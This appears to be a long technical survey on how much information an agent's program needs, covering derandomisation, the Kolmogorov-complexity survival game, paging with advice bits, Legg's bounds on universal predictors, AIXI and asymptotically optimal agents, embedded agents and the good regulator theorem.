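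| Player | Program length | States | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays heads | a few bits | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the opponent's last move | a few bits | 2 | 0 |
| Plays the binary digits of π | a few bits | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Recites 10,000 stored coin tosses | about 10,000 bits | about 10,000 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin every round | a few bits | 1 | 10,000 |

"A few bits" means a constant that depends on the programming language, plus about log N bits if the player has to know when to stop. The one-state automaton in the last row can toss coins during play, unlike Ben-Porath's automata.

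An automaton with n states has a program of at most about 2n log n + n bits, which is enough to write out all its moves and transitions. A short program can also describe an automaton with many states. For example, a winning automaton of Makarov's type has around 2^n states, but a program of about log n bits can describe it as the first one, in some standard order, that beats every n-state opponent.

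Program length is the natural measure of how much a designer has to tell an agent about its environment. It is a poor measure of how much the agent has to remember while it plays, since a short program can recite the digits of π but no small automaton can. The number of states measures memory, but it doesn't distinguish the digits of π from a list of coin tosses. Neither measures how safe a player is from an opponent who has read its program. That depends only on the player's random bits, apart from any protection it gets from the opponent's lack of computing time.

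### Surviving forever

In all these games, the player aims for a score after a certain number of rounds or a good long-run average. The survival game described at the beginning is harsher, because the player wins only if the game never ends. The environment replies with 0 until it finds a description of the player's moves more than d bits shorter than the moves themselves, and then the player loses.

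A coin-flipper will probably survive. A string y of n bits is fatal if K(y) < n − d. The coin-flipper's first n moves match a given fatal string y with probability 2^(−n), which is less than 2^(−K(y)) × 2^(−d). The sum of 2^(−K(y)) over all strings is at most 1, so the chance of ever playing a fatal string is below 2^(−d). With d = 10, the coin-flipper survives forever with probability above 99.9%.

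Suppose a deterministic player has a 1,000-bit program. Since the replies never vary, the program and the number n determine the player's first n moves, so those moves have a description of about 1,000 + 2 log n bits, plus a constant. Soon after move 1,000, this description is more than d bits shorter than the moves. The environment may not find it immediately, because on turn t it runs each candidate description for only t steps. But it rechecks the early moves with more time each turn, so it eventually finds a short enough description and the player loses.

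A longer or slower program only delays this, though a slow one can delay it for an extremely long time. For any number of rounds N, a short program can search for N moves that the environment won't reject within N turns, and then play them. Besides a fixed amount of code, the program only needs a description of N, which is very short for a number like 10^100. The search takes so long that the environment can't reproduce it in the time available. So a short program can survive 10^100 rounds, even though it eventually fails.

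This is why reaching a goal differs from avoiding a loss forever. The derandomisation theorem relies on the fact that a finite sequence of moves can guarantee a win, but no finite sequence can guarantee survival forever. For every N, some deterministic program survives N rounds, but no single program survives for all N.

If d is large enough, the uncomputable tables of moves that survive include Hu's complex sequences and the binary digits of Ω, the halting probability.

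Epstein suggests that some survival games might be derandomised under further assumptions. One sufficient assumption is that a program can calculate, to any desired precision, the coin-flipper's chance of surviving forever. It can then also calculate that chance after any sequence of moves. Before each move, the current chance is the average of the chances after playing 0 and after playing 1, so at least one move doesn't reduce it. A deterministic player can estimate both chances and choose the move with the higher estimate, making its estimates more precise each time so that the errors never add up to more than half of the original chance. The chance then never reaches zero, and the player never loses. Therefore, no program can calculate the coin-flipper's chance of survival in Epstein's game to any desired precision.

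## Managing a cache without knowing future requests

In many practical problems, unlike in the survival game, the environment doesn't react to what the agent does. The agent's only difficulty is that it doesn't know what will come next. A standard example is managing a computer's cache, a small, fast memory with room for k pages of data.

Requests for pages arrive one at a time. If the requested page isn't in the cache, the computer has to fetch it from slower memory. Each such fetch is called a page fault, and the goal is to have as few as possible. When the cache is full, the algorithm also has to choose a page to evict to make room for the new one. Computer scientists call this problem paging, and they call an algorithm online if it has to make such choices without seeing the rest of the input.

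If every request is for a new page, even a perfect algorithm faults every time, so a count of faults means little by itself. Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues (2017), in *Online Algorithms with Advice*, use the standard comparison with an optimal algorithm that sees all the requests in advance. An online algorithm is c-competitive if, on every sequence of requests,

faults ≤ c × (faults of the optimal algorithm) + a constant,

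where the constant doesn't depend on the sequence. The competitive ratio is the smallest c for which this holds. For a randomised algorithm, the average number of faults takes the place of the actual number.

### What coin flips save

Suppose the cache holds 100 pages and there are 101 pages. Anyone who knows a deterministic algorithm can keep requesting the one page missing from its cache, so it faults on every request. The optimal algorithm evicts the page whose next request is furthest in the future. It doesn't fault again until that request arrives, and by then each of the 99 other pages it kept has been requested at least once, so it faults at most once per 100 requests. No deterministic algorithm can therefore have a ratio below 100, or below k for a cache of k pages. Evicting the page that has gone unused for longest achieves a ratio of k.

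A randomised algorithm can do much better, provided the sequence is fixed before the coins land. The best possible ratio is then the k-th harmonic number,

H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

which is about 5.2 for k = 100.

We can see why no algorithm can beat H_k by drawing each request at random from the 101 pages. Whatever the algorithm keeps in its cache, it faults with probability at least 1/101 on each request. We divide the sequence into phases, starting a new phase whenever the 101st different page of the current one is requested. A phase lasts 101 × H_100 requests on average, or about 524, so the algorithm faults about 5.2 times per phase. The optimal algorithm faults only once per phase, because at the start of each phase it evicts the page that will start the next one.

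### One list of seeds for every sequence

A randomised algorithm's seed is the string of coin flips it uses. By the averaging argument, for any given sequence of requests, some seed does at least as well as the average. But the right seed depends on the sequence, and it may be thousands of bits long.

Böckenhauer, Komm and colleagues (2017), in *On the advice complexity of the k-server problem*, proved that a few bits are enough to specify a good seed if we accept a slightly higher cost. Let I(n) be the number of possible inputs of length n. If a randomised algorithm is c-competitive, then for any ε > 0 there is a deterministic algorithm that is (1 + ε)c-competitive and receives at most

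2⌈log⌈log n⌉⌉ + ⌈log n⌉ + log(⌊log I(n) / log(1 + ε)⌋ + 1)

bits of advice about the input before it starts. The half-brackets mean rounding up or down to a whole number. The first two terms encode the input's length in self-delimiting form, and the last picks a seed from a list.

Mikkelsen (2015), in *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future*, proves that a suitable list exists by drawing seeds at random. Costs are never negative, so Markov's inequality applies: on any given input, a random seed costs more than 1 + ε times the average with probability of at most 1/(1 + ε). The chance that t independent seeds all cost too much is at most (1 + ε)^(−t). Adding this up over all the inputs, the chance that the list fails on even one of them is at most

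I(n) × (1 + ε)^(−t).

Once t exceeds log I(n) / log(1 + ε), this is below 1, so some list of t seeds contains a good seed for every input, whereas the random list in the proof for locks could miss a few atypical locks.

For 1,000 requests over 64 pages, with ε = 0.1, there are 64^1,000 = 2^6,000 possible inputs. Since log₂ 1.1 is about 0.1375, 43,636 seeds are enough. Specifying one seed takes 16 bits, and encoding the input's length takes another 18. If the cache holds 32 of the 64 pages, the best deterministic ratio without advice is 32 and the best randomised ratio is about 4.06. With these 34 bits of advice, a deterministic algorithm achieves a ratio of about 4.46, which is within 10% of the randomised one.

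A smaller ε also adds few bits. Staying within 0.1% of the randomised algorithm takes a list of about 4.2 million seeds, or 22 bits instead of 16. The number of pages has little effect on the seed's length either. Since only the pattern of repeated requests affects the faults, an algorithm can number the pages in order of first appearance. There are then at most 1,000! patterns, so the seed takes 16 bits for ε = 0.1 even with unlimited pages.

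Epstein's theorem for the labyrinth gives a smaller figure for most individual sequences. At least one seed in 11 stays within 10% of the average, so the bound is about 3.5 bits plus halting information, to logarithmic precision. The list of 43,636 seeds is longer because it must work for every sequence, including any with a lot of halting information.

### Who supplies the advice

The theory assumes an oracle that sees the whole input in advance and has unlimited computing power. The oracle doesn't need to send the list of seeds, because the algorithm can work it out. *Advice Complexity* (Komm, 2016) gives a method that needs no random draws. Once the algorithm knows n, it simulates the randomised algorithm on every input of that length with every seed, and puts the results in a table with one row per input and one column per seed. At least one column has an average no higher than the randomised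 algorithm's ratio. That column's seed is good enough for at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the inputs, again by Markov's inequality. The algorithm adds the seed to its list, crosses off those inputs and repeats with the rest.

Komm's example has eight seeds and nine inputs. The first seed chosen handles six of the inputs and a second handles the other three, so one bit is enough to choose between the two seeds. The oracle gets the same list by following the same procedure, so it sends only the position of a seed that suits the actual input.

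A real program can sometimes serve as the oracle. Boyar and colleagues describe a use in data compression, where the compressor has access to the whole file. It can try three online algorithms, keep the best result, and use two bits at the start of the compressed file to record which algorithm it chose. The decompressor reads those bits first.

A deterministic algorithm doesn't need an oracle if the environment supplies the randomness. Borodin, Karavasilis and Zhang (2025) study inputs that arrive in random order, and show how the algorithm can extract random bits from that order. For example, if two different items arrive in random order, each is equally likely to come first, so the algorithm gets one unbiased bit.

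### Two costs that can't be avoided

Komm shows that the factor 1 + ε can't be dropped in general. Suppose an algorithm has to guess n − 1 bits, one at a time. Its penalty is 1 if every guess is right and n otherwise. Guessing at random gives an average penalty very slightly below n. A deterministic algorithm with fewer than n − 1 bits of advice has to use the same advice for two different inputs, so its penalty is n on at least one of them. For n = 1,000, matching the random guesser exactly therefore takes 999 bits of advice. If even a tiny increase over the random guesser's average is allowed, no advice is needed, because the penalty is never more than n.

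Mikkelsen shows that the bits for picking a seed are also necessary for some problems. Suppose an algorithm must choose one of 2^100 objects, and the environment then forbids 100 of them. A random choice is almost certainly safe. A deterministic algorithm with six bits of advice can make at most 64 different choices, and the environment can forbid them all, so the algorithm needs at least seven bits. In general, the number of bits required grows in proportion to log log I(n), as in the theorem. Mikkelsen designed this problem to prove that the bits are necessary, and Boyar and colleagues know of no natural problem where replacing randomness takes more than a constant multiple of log n bits.

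### Beating the coin-flipper

An oracle that knows the future could presumably give an algorithm more useful advice than which coin flips to imitate. In paging, one bit per request is enough for a perfect result. The bit indicates whether the optimal algorithm keeps the requested page until its next request, and the online algorithm evicts only pages that the optimal one would not keep. Komm proves that a perfect result requires at least (log k)/(2k) bits per request, or about 33 bits per 1,000 requests for k = 100.

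With less advice, the results for a cache of 100 pages are as follows:

| Total advice for n requests | Best competitive ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 3 bits | between 12.5 and 34.3 |
| 6 bits | between 5.2 and 21.2 |
| A large constant number of bits | just above 5.2 |
| Any amount that grows more slowly than n | no better than 5.2 |
| n bits | 1 |

Three bits of advice in total cut the ratio by about two thirds or more, however long the sequence is. But Mikkelsen proves that getting the ratio below H_k takes an amount of advice proportional to n.

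The reason is that the random sequence used to prove the limit of H_k consists of many independent phases. With b bits of advice and r phases, the algorithm learns only b/r bits about each phase on average. When b grows more slowly than n, this share tends to zero, and the advice makes the next phase almost no easier to predict. Mikkelsen quantifies this for repeated zero-sum games. In matching pennies, 1,000 bits of advice about a million rounds can't guarantee an average of more than about 54% wins.

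The lower bound covers every kind of hint, such as the number of requests or a list of the most popular pages. If the hint's length doesn't grow in proportion to the input, it can't guarantee a better competitive ratio than randomization does.

The argument works for problems in which an adversary can string together many independent rounds and the costs add up. It doesn't work for ski rental, where a skier who doesn't know how long the good weather will last has to decide when to stop renting and buy. Komm points out that one bit of advice is enough for a perfect decision, because it can tell the skier whether to buy on the first day. The skier has only one decision to get right, so the advice doesn't have to cover many rounds.

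For paging and several related problems, Mikkelsen proves that a deterministic algorithm can achieve a given ratio with advice that grows more slowly than n exactly when a randomised algorithm can achieve it with no advice, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the ratio. The seed list shows how to replace randomness with advice. For a constant amount of advice, the converse follows from earlier work by Avrim Blum and Carl Burch. An algorithm with b bits of advice amounts to a choice among 2^b deterministic algorithms. Blum and Burch's randomised method tracks the costs of all of them and tends to follow those with the lowest so far. Its average cost is close to that of the best one, plus an amount proportional to b that doesn't depend on n.

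This equivalence also applies to the k-server problem, in which k servers move around a space to meet requests and the aim is to minimise the total distance they travel. Paging is the special case in which all distances are equal. Researchers had conjectured that a randomised algorithm could achieve a ratio of order log k in every space. *The randomized k-server conjecture is false* (2023) refuted this. Mikkelsen's result then implies that advice that grows more slowly than n can't guarantee that ratio in every finite space either.

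A ratio of order (log k)² is possible in some spaces with very little advice. *Randomized k-Server in Polynomial Time* (Coester and Cosson, 2026) shows how to run any randomised algorithm on certain tree-shaped spaces with only a multiple of log k random bits, which increases the ratio by a constant factor. Advice is at least as useful as random bits, so a deterministic algorithm needs no more advice than that. The amount doesn't depend on the number of requests, which removes the log n term of the general theorem.

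### Programs that don't know when to stop

Komm's method for building the list is a program, but nobody could run it on 2^6,000 inputs. Mikkelsen notes that the list only has to exist if an online algorithm may be any mathematical function, as in some models. A program has to find the list by exhaustive search, so it must be given n. Other problems require this information, but paging doesn't, because a constant amount of advice works for sequences of every length.

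For example, suppose the player in the survival game earns one point for each round it survives. The replies never vary before the player loses, so there is only one input of each length. A player that flips coins will probably earn every point. Any deterministic program eventually loses, so its share of the possible points shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

A fixed number of advice bits, b, doesn't help, because the player can only choose among 2^b deterministic programs, and after some round all of them have lost. But a program can last for any number of rounds if it is given that number in advance. The list therefore needs only one seed, and the only advice in the theorem is the input's length.

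The oracle only needs to send an upper limit on the number of rounds, n. For example, it could send the smallest whole number j for which n is at most 2^(2^j). For a game of 10^100 rounds, j is only 9. The advice can grow extremely slowly, but it has to keep growing. The player already knows every future request, and needs advice only because no program can compute a table of moves that lets the player survive forever.

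## Predicting every simple sequence

An algorithm that could predict every page request could manage a cache perfectly. No algorithm can predict requests chosen at random, but many sequences follow a rule that a program can work out from the early terms. How long must a single agent's program be for it to learn to predict every sequence with a description of at most n bits?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) answers this for sequences of bits. A predictor reads the bits so far and predicts the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it is always right, though nobody has to know when that point has come. The predictor has unlimited time and memory. As with page requests, the agent's actions don't affect the sequence.

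A predictor can learn any single sequence if it contains the program that generates that sequence. Often a much shorter predictor is enough. If 1,000 coin tosses are followed by zeros forever, the program "always predict 0" learns the sequence. If a block of 1,000 coin tosses repeats forever, a short program can learn it by looking for the shortest repeating block that fits the data. Both sequences have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the predictor needs almost none of those bits in advance.

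### The opposite sequence

Every computable predictor nevertheless has a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. Running the predictor on the empty history and flipping its prediction gives the first bit. Running it on the bits so far and flipping its prediction gives each later bit. For a predictor that starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

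A program for the opposite sequence consists of the predictor and a few lines of code, so

K(opposite sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + a constant.

An opponent in matching pennies can use the same trick against a deterministic player. Now take a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. Therefore

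K(predictor) ≥ n − a constant.

Randomising the predictor doesn't help. A program can estimate the probability that the predictor will output 1, then write whichever bit the predictor is less likely to output. The predictor is then right about half the time at best, which is roughly what guessing would achieve.

For every n, Legg constructs a single sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The construction starts with a combined predictor that tallies the mistakes of all the shorter ones and copies whichever has made the fewest. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the combined predictor predicts, so the current leader is wrong at every step and every predictor's tally grows without limit. The combined predictor, and therefore the sequence, can be described in about n bits, because the main information required is how many of the programs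 shorter than n bits are genuine predictors.

### One number is enough

The lower bound is nearly exact. Suppose a predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. To predict bit t + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced t + 1 bits. It then takes the first of those h programs, in a fixed order, whose output matches every bit seen so far, and predicts that program's bit t + 1.

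Early on, the h programs may include some that later stall. Each of those stalls at some point, so for large enough t the h programs are exactly the ones that run forever. One of them generates the true sequence, and any that generate a different sequence eventually disagree with the data. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many mistakes.

Since h is less than 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 + 2 log(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, that is 1,021 bits, plus some fixed code.

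With a complete list of which programs halt, the predictor wouldn't need h. It could look up whether each program ever reaches bit t + 1, and copy the first one that does and also fits the data. A predictor of fixed size could then learn every computable sequence. So the n bits substitute for knowledge about which programs halt, the same kind of information that some of the locks required.

### Predictors that nobody can verify

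Legg uses the lower bound to show that we can't identify the most powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose that a consistent formal system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, could prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A search program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first such proof, and print its predictor. For large n, this leads to the same contradiction as a program that computes K: a search program of about 2 log n bits, plus a constant, would print a predictor with a complexity of at least n, minus a constant.

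So for every n above some threshold m, the system can't prove this about any predictor, even though suitable predictors exist. Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

In the predictor that stores h, the only obstacle is h, because anyone can write down the rest of the code. So for large n the system must be unable to prove the value of h. Weaker guarantees can still be easy to prove, such as that a short program learns every repeating sequence.

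### Environments that reward the other action

Prediction is a special case of acting. Suppose each observation now includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program. The agent has two actions, up and down. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the action that the copy would not take, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 0 on every turn, although it could have gotten 1 each time by doing the opposite.

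This environment's program is only slightly longer than the agent's. So, as with prediction, a deterministic agent that does well in every environment of complexity up to n needs at least n bits, minus a constant.

The upper bound is harder to carry over because actions can have permanent consequences. If one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 on every turn and the other to a reward of 0 forever, the agent again has only one guess at a bit, and no deterministic agent guesses right in both environments. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing the agent with the best it could do from its current position, even if it got there by mistake.

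An agent can meet that standard when there are only finitely many possible deterministic environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove that an agent eventually acts optimally if it acts as though it were in the most favourable environment still consistent with its history. If its rewards fall short of what that environment would give, the agent discards it, which can happen only finitely often. The environments of complexity up to n form a finite class, and the agent can use a number like h to identify which programs are genuine environments. So about n + 2 log n bits should again be enough for an agent that eventually gets within any chosen margin of the optimum.

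### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is a single agent meant for all computable environments, however complex. It gives an environment program of length L the weight 2^(−L) and maximises its expected total reward under the resulting mixture, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets out. Epstein's mixture of chess players weights agents similarly.

Suppose the agent has taken actions a₁ … a_t and received observations e₁ … e_t. The mixture assigns this course of events the weight

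ξ(e₁ … e_t | a₁ … a_t) = the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that answer those actions with those observations.

The sum excludes programs that contradict the history. AIXI then considers every possible continuation up to the end of its life, weights each by ξ, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will also choose the best action on every later turn.

AIXI's definition fits in a paragraph, but no program can carry it out, because a program can only approximate the weights from below, as with Epstein's mixture. The lower bound on program length therefore doesn't apply to AIXI. The diagonal argument fails too, because an environment that rewards whatever AIXI doesn't do would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. AIXI therefore doesn't have to handle that environment.

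Even AIXI doesn't do well in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all the environments, weighted by the mixture. Another agent may do much better in a particular environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI doesn't act optimally even in the long run. In some cases, it stops exploring too soon.

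The choice of programming language can also matter a great deal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a language in which one particular environment has a very short program. This environment behaves like the whole mixture as long as the agent follows some fixed policy π, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Unless AIXI expects almost no reward from π, it follows π, even if π is a bad policy. It never learns that departing would not actually end its rewards, because this environment looks exactly like the mixture while the agent follows π. Switching languages changes K by only a constant, but here that constant is enough to determine the agent's policy.

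### Acting well in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter consider two versions of the question of whether some other agent, computable or not, could eventually act well in every computable environment. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent gets ever closer to the best possible future reward from its current position. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to do so on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. Both versions give later rewards less weight.

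No deterministic agent achieves the strong version, however long its program. In an environment where up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of down, since each run would lose it a fixed share of its remaining value. A second environment is the same except that, after that time, a long enough run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 per turn. The agent never plays such a run, so from then on it falls short of the optimum by at least 1/4.

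The weak version is possible if each turn's reward counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. On turn t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions. If its current model were making it lose much reward, one of these bursts would eventually happen to follow the true optimal policy for long enough to prove the model wrong. The agent can discard only finitely many models before it reaches the true one, so it must settle on a model that is good enough.

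The agent isn't computable, because no program can list exactly the computable environments. It also flips coins, but an infinite record of coin tosses made in advance can replace them. The agent succeeds with probability 1 in each environment, and there are only countably many environments, so almost any such record works for all of them. Lattimore and Hutter describe a deterministic version that uses fixed random sequences. As with the secret sequences in matching pennies, replacing the coins takes an infinite amount of information.

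A more far-sighted agent may not achieve even weak optimality. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is weakly optimal for one discount function, in which half of the remaining value at age t always lies beyond age 2t. Exploring far enough ahead would take up too much of the agent's life.

Randomised agents can do better than any deterministic one here. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. The expected gap between this agent and the optimum goes to zero, even if the environment is random. But the agent doesn't achieve the strong version of asymptotic optimality, because in some environments it keeps drawing wrong environments forever, and each time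 it follows the wrong policy for a whole stretch.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that avoids this weakness, provided its planning horizon doesn't keep growing. The agent explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and decides again on every turn whether to continue. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. The agent's expected loss from exploring at any given moment therefore falls to almost nothing, even if it never stops exploring for good.

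Flipping all of this agent's coins in advance doesn't produce an equally good deterministic agent. If almost every resulting table were strongly optimal in each deterministic environment, some table would be strongly optimal in all of them, which Lattimore and Hutter rule out. Just before an exploratory stretch, an agent that flips coins as it goes still has only a small chance of exploring, but an agent with a table is certain to explore, so its expected reward falls by the full amount lost through exploring.

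Neither kind of optimality means that an agent is safe or useful. An agent that walks into a trap on its first turn has nothing left to gain, so every later action is optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because they might contain treasure. Cohen and colleagues note that no program, even a randomized one, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

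### Does a more capable AI have to be more complex?

Legg's theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including ones that are almost impossible to compute. It therefore doesn't show that AI systems must become more complex, and so harder to interpret, as they become more capable, although some people have cited it as evidence for this in online discussions.

Legg's paper describes a predictor of fixed size that eventually predicts any sequence for which some program produces the t-th bit within 2^t steps, for all large t. After seeing t bits, the predictor runs every program of up to t bits for 2^(t+1) steps. It finds the first one that reproduces the data and outputs another bit, and predicts that bit. One can replace 2^t with 2^(2^t) or any other computable limit. The sequences that require long predictors take longer to compute than any such limit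 allows, and Legg calls them practically impossible to compute. If the patterns in the world can be computed in any reasonable time, the theorem does not imply that a program that learns them must be long.

This short predictor is far too slow to use. To predict bit 101, it may need about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, is also short and slow. He designed it to be superior to any other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per turn, but it needs about t × 2^l steps per turn itself. Its program contains only some fixed code and the numbers t and l, so raising l from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds only a few bits. Practical systems have to be much faster, so they may need longer programs. Legg notes that the lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, but a predictor can have high complexity on such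 a measure because it is slow, even if its program is short.

The theorem also counts only the bits in the program before the first observation. A short program that learns a repeating block of 1,000 coin tosses ends up with 1,000 bits in its memory that it didn't have at the start. Similarly, a neural network can start from a fairly short training program and take most of its information from the data. Its learned parts may well be complex because the data are complex. Complexity also doesn't measure how hard something is to interpret, since a list of coin tosses is as complex as a string can be but contains nothing to understand.

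The lower bound could matter in practice if the environment contained an opponent that adapted to the agent. Lattimore and Hutter say the world doesn't generally seem adversarial in this way, but that an environment that is itself a learning agent could lead to "a complexity arms race without bound".

### Agents inside the world they predict

An agent that shares its environment with other learning agents may have to predict agents like itself. AIXI can't do this, because all the environments it considers are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so none of them contains a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who acts on the game from the outside.

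One solution is to let the environments consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about how programs with access to that same oracle will behave. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, contradicting any fixed answer, so in such cases the oracle answers at random. A version of AIXI that uses the oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can contain agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of outputs, a program can approximate such an oracle by revising its answers until they settle, although in general nobody can tell when an answer is final.

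A simpler idea is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, using one universal distribution for both. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail in a very easy environment, where the observation repeats the agent's last action. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predictions never become reliable, though it is not known whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments.

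Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each agent assigns weights to programs that describe whole universes, including the agent itself, and shorter programs get more weight. A program is shorter if the agents in its universe share much of their code, because it needs to contain the shared code only once. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to do the same.

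Agents that model themselves can also learn to act well. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. The proof assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers.

All these agents have unlimited computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies a finite agent that runs inside its environment, like a machine built from cells in Conway's Game of Life (a grid whose cells switch on and off by a simple rule). The environment always has more capacity than the agent. The agent's goal is to keep producing behaviour that is complex but predictable from its past, and it falls short if it stops learning. In experiments, deep nonlinear networks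 had trouble sustaining this behaviour, while larger deep linear networks did better than smaller ones.

An environment that is bigger in this sense needn't have a longer description. The rules of the Game of Life take a few lines, and a simple starting pattern takes a few more. A program that runs such a world and reads off the agent at a given place and time is also a description of the agent, so

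K(agent) ≤ K(world) + the number of bits needed to locate the agent, up to a constant.

If the world has a short program, most of the information in a complex agent is therefore its address.

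## A regulator that keeps a system steady

The theorems about the chess champion leave open whether a successful agent has to share any information with its environment. An agent that beats a fixed list of rock-paper-scissors moves shares the whole list, but one that wins by always playing 7 shares almost nothing.

Much of the research on what a successful agent must know about its environment is about regulators, which are agents that keep some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

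### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some random state, the regulator responds with an action, and the state and action determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, it minimises the outcome's entropy. For example, a greenhouse may face cold, mild or hot weather. If the regulator heats it in cold weather, cools it in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, so that the temperature is always 20 °C, the entropy is zero.

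To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chooses the action that leads to it, the entropy falls. So in any state, all the actions that a best regulator might take lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator always takes the same one. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

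This is closer to a derandomisation result than to a claim about knowledge, because it shows only that a good regulator doesn't need to act randomly. Suppose the greenhouse has a valve that floods it with ice water and brings it to 0 °C in any weather. A regulator that always opens the valve achieves zero entropy and is as simple as possible, so it counts as good. Its action is a constant function of the weather and so reveals nothing about the weather. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that critics have objected that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim.

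### A copy of the disturbance

Control theory has a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s. In Ruffini's summary, it applies to linear systems whose laws don't change over time and to disturbances that follow a fixed linear rule. A controller that cancels every such disturbance exactly in the long run, even if the system's properties change slightly, must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbances.

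For example, suppose a house needs 2 kW of heat to stay at 20 °C, and the thermostat supplies 1 kW for every degree below that target. At exactly 20 °C the heater would be off, so the house settles a little under two degrees too cold. A better thermostat has an integrator, which keeps a running total of the error, and it sets the heat according to that total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then it has reached the value that supplies 2 kW. The integrator keeps producing a constant signal when the error is zero, and the disturbance it cancels, the house's heat loss, is also constant. To cancel a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

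The copy can be very short. The thermostat's program needs a line of code for the integrator but not the number 2, which feedback supplies. Similarly, an oscillator needs the frequency in advance but gets the wave's size and timing from feedback.

The principle applies only when regulation is exact. A thermostat that switches the heater fully on or off lets the temperature cycle around the target. It contains no integrator, but most people would call it a good enough regulator. No equally general version of the principle holds for nonlinear systems without further assumptions.

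### What a controller gains from each bit it observes

In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound that doesn't require exact regulation. Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the controller's action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X;C),

where H is entropy, D is the most entropy that any fixed action could remove from any starting distribution, and I(X;C) is the average number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state.

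Once we know the controller's action, the average uncertainty about the starting state is H(X) − I(X;C). The action then removes at most D more. Uncertainty about the final state can't be lower when we don't know the action than when we do, so H(X′) is at least H(X) − I(X;C) − D.

For example, suppose a dial is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, which is three bits of entropy, and the controller can turn it by any number of steps. Turning it by a fixed amount only shuffles the positions, so D is zero. A controller that observes which half the dial is in can always turn it to the first half. That leaves four positions, or two bits of entropy, so observing one bit has removed one bit of entropy. But if the dial also has a reset button, D is three bits, and the controller can remove all the entropy without observing anything.

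### Regulation as compression

Ruffini studies regulators with the tools of algorithmic information theory, without assuming linear laws or a probability distribution over the system's states. A world W and a regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, during which the world outputs N bits. The same world also runs with a null regulator, which sends only zeros. The regulator's score is the gap

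Δ = K(output with the null regulator) − K(output with R).

R is a good regulator if Δ is positive, and it contains a model of the world if W and R share information. All descriptions in this section take N as given.

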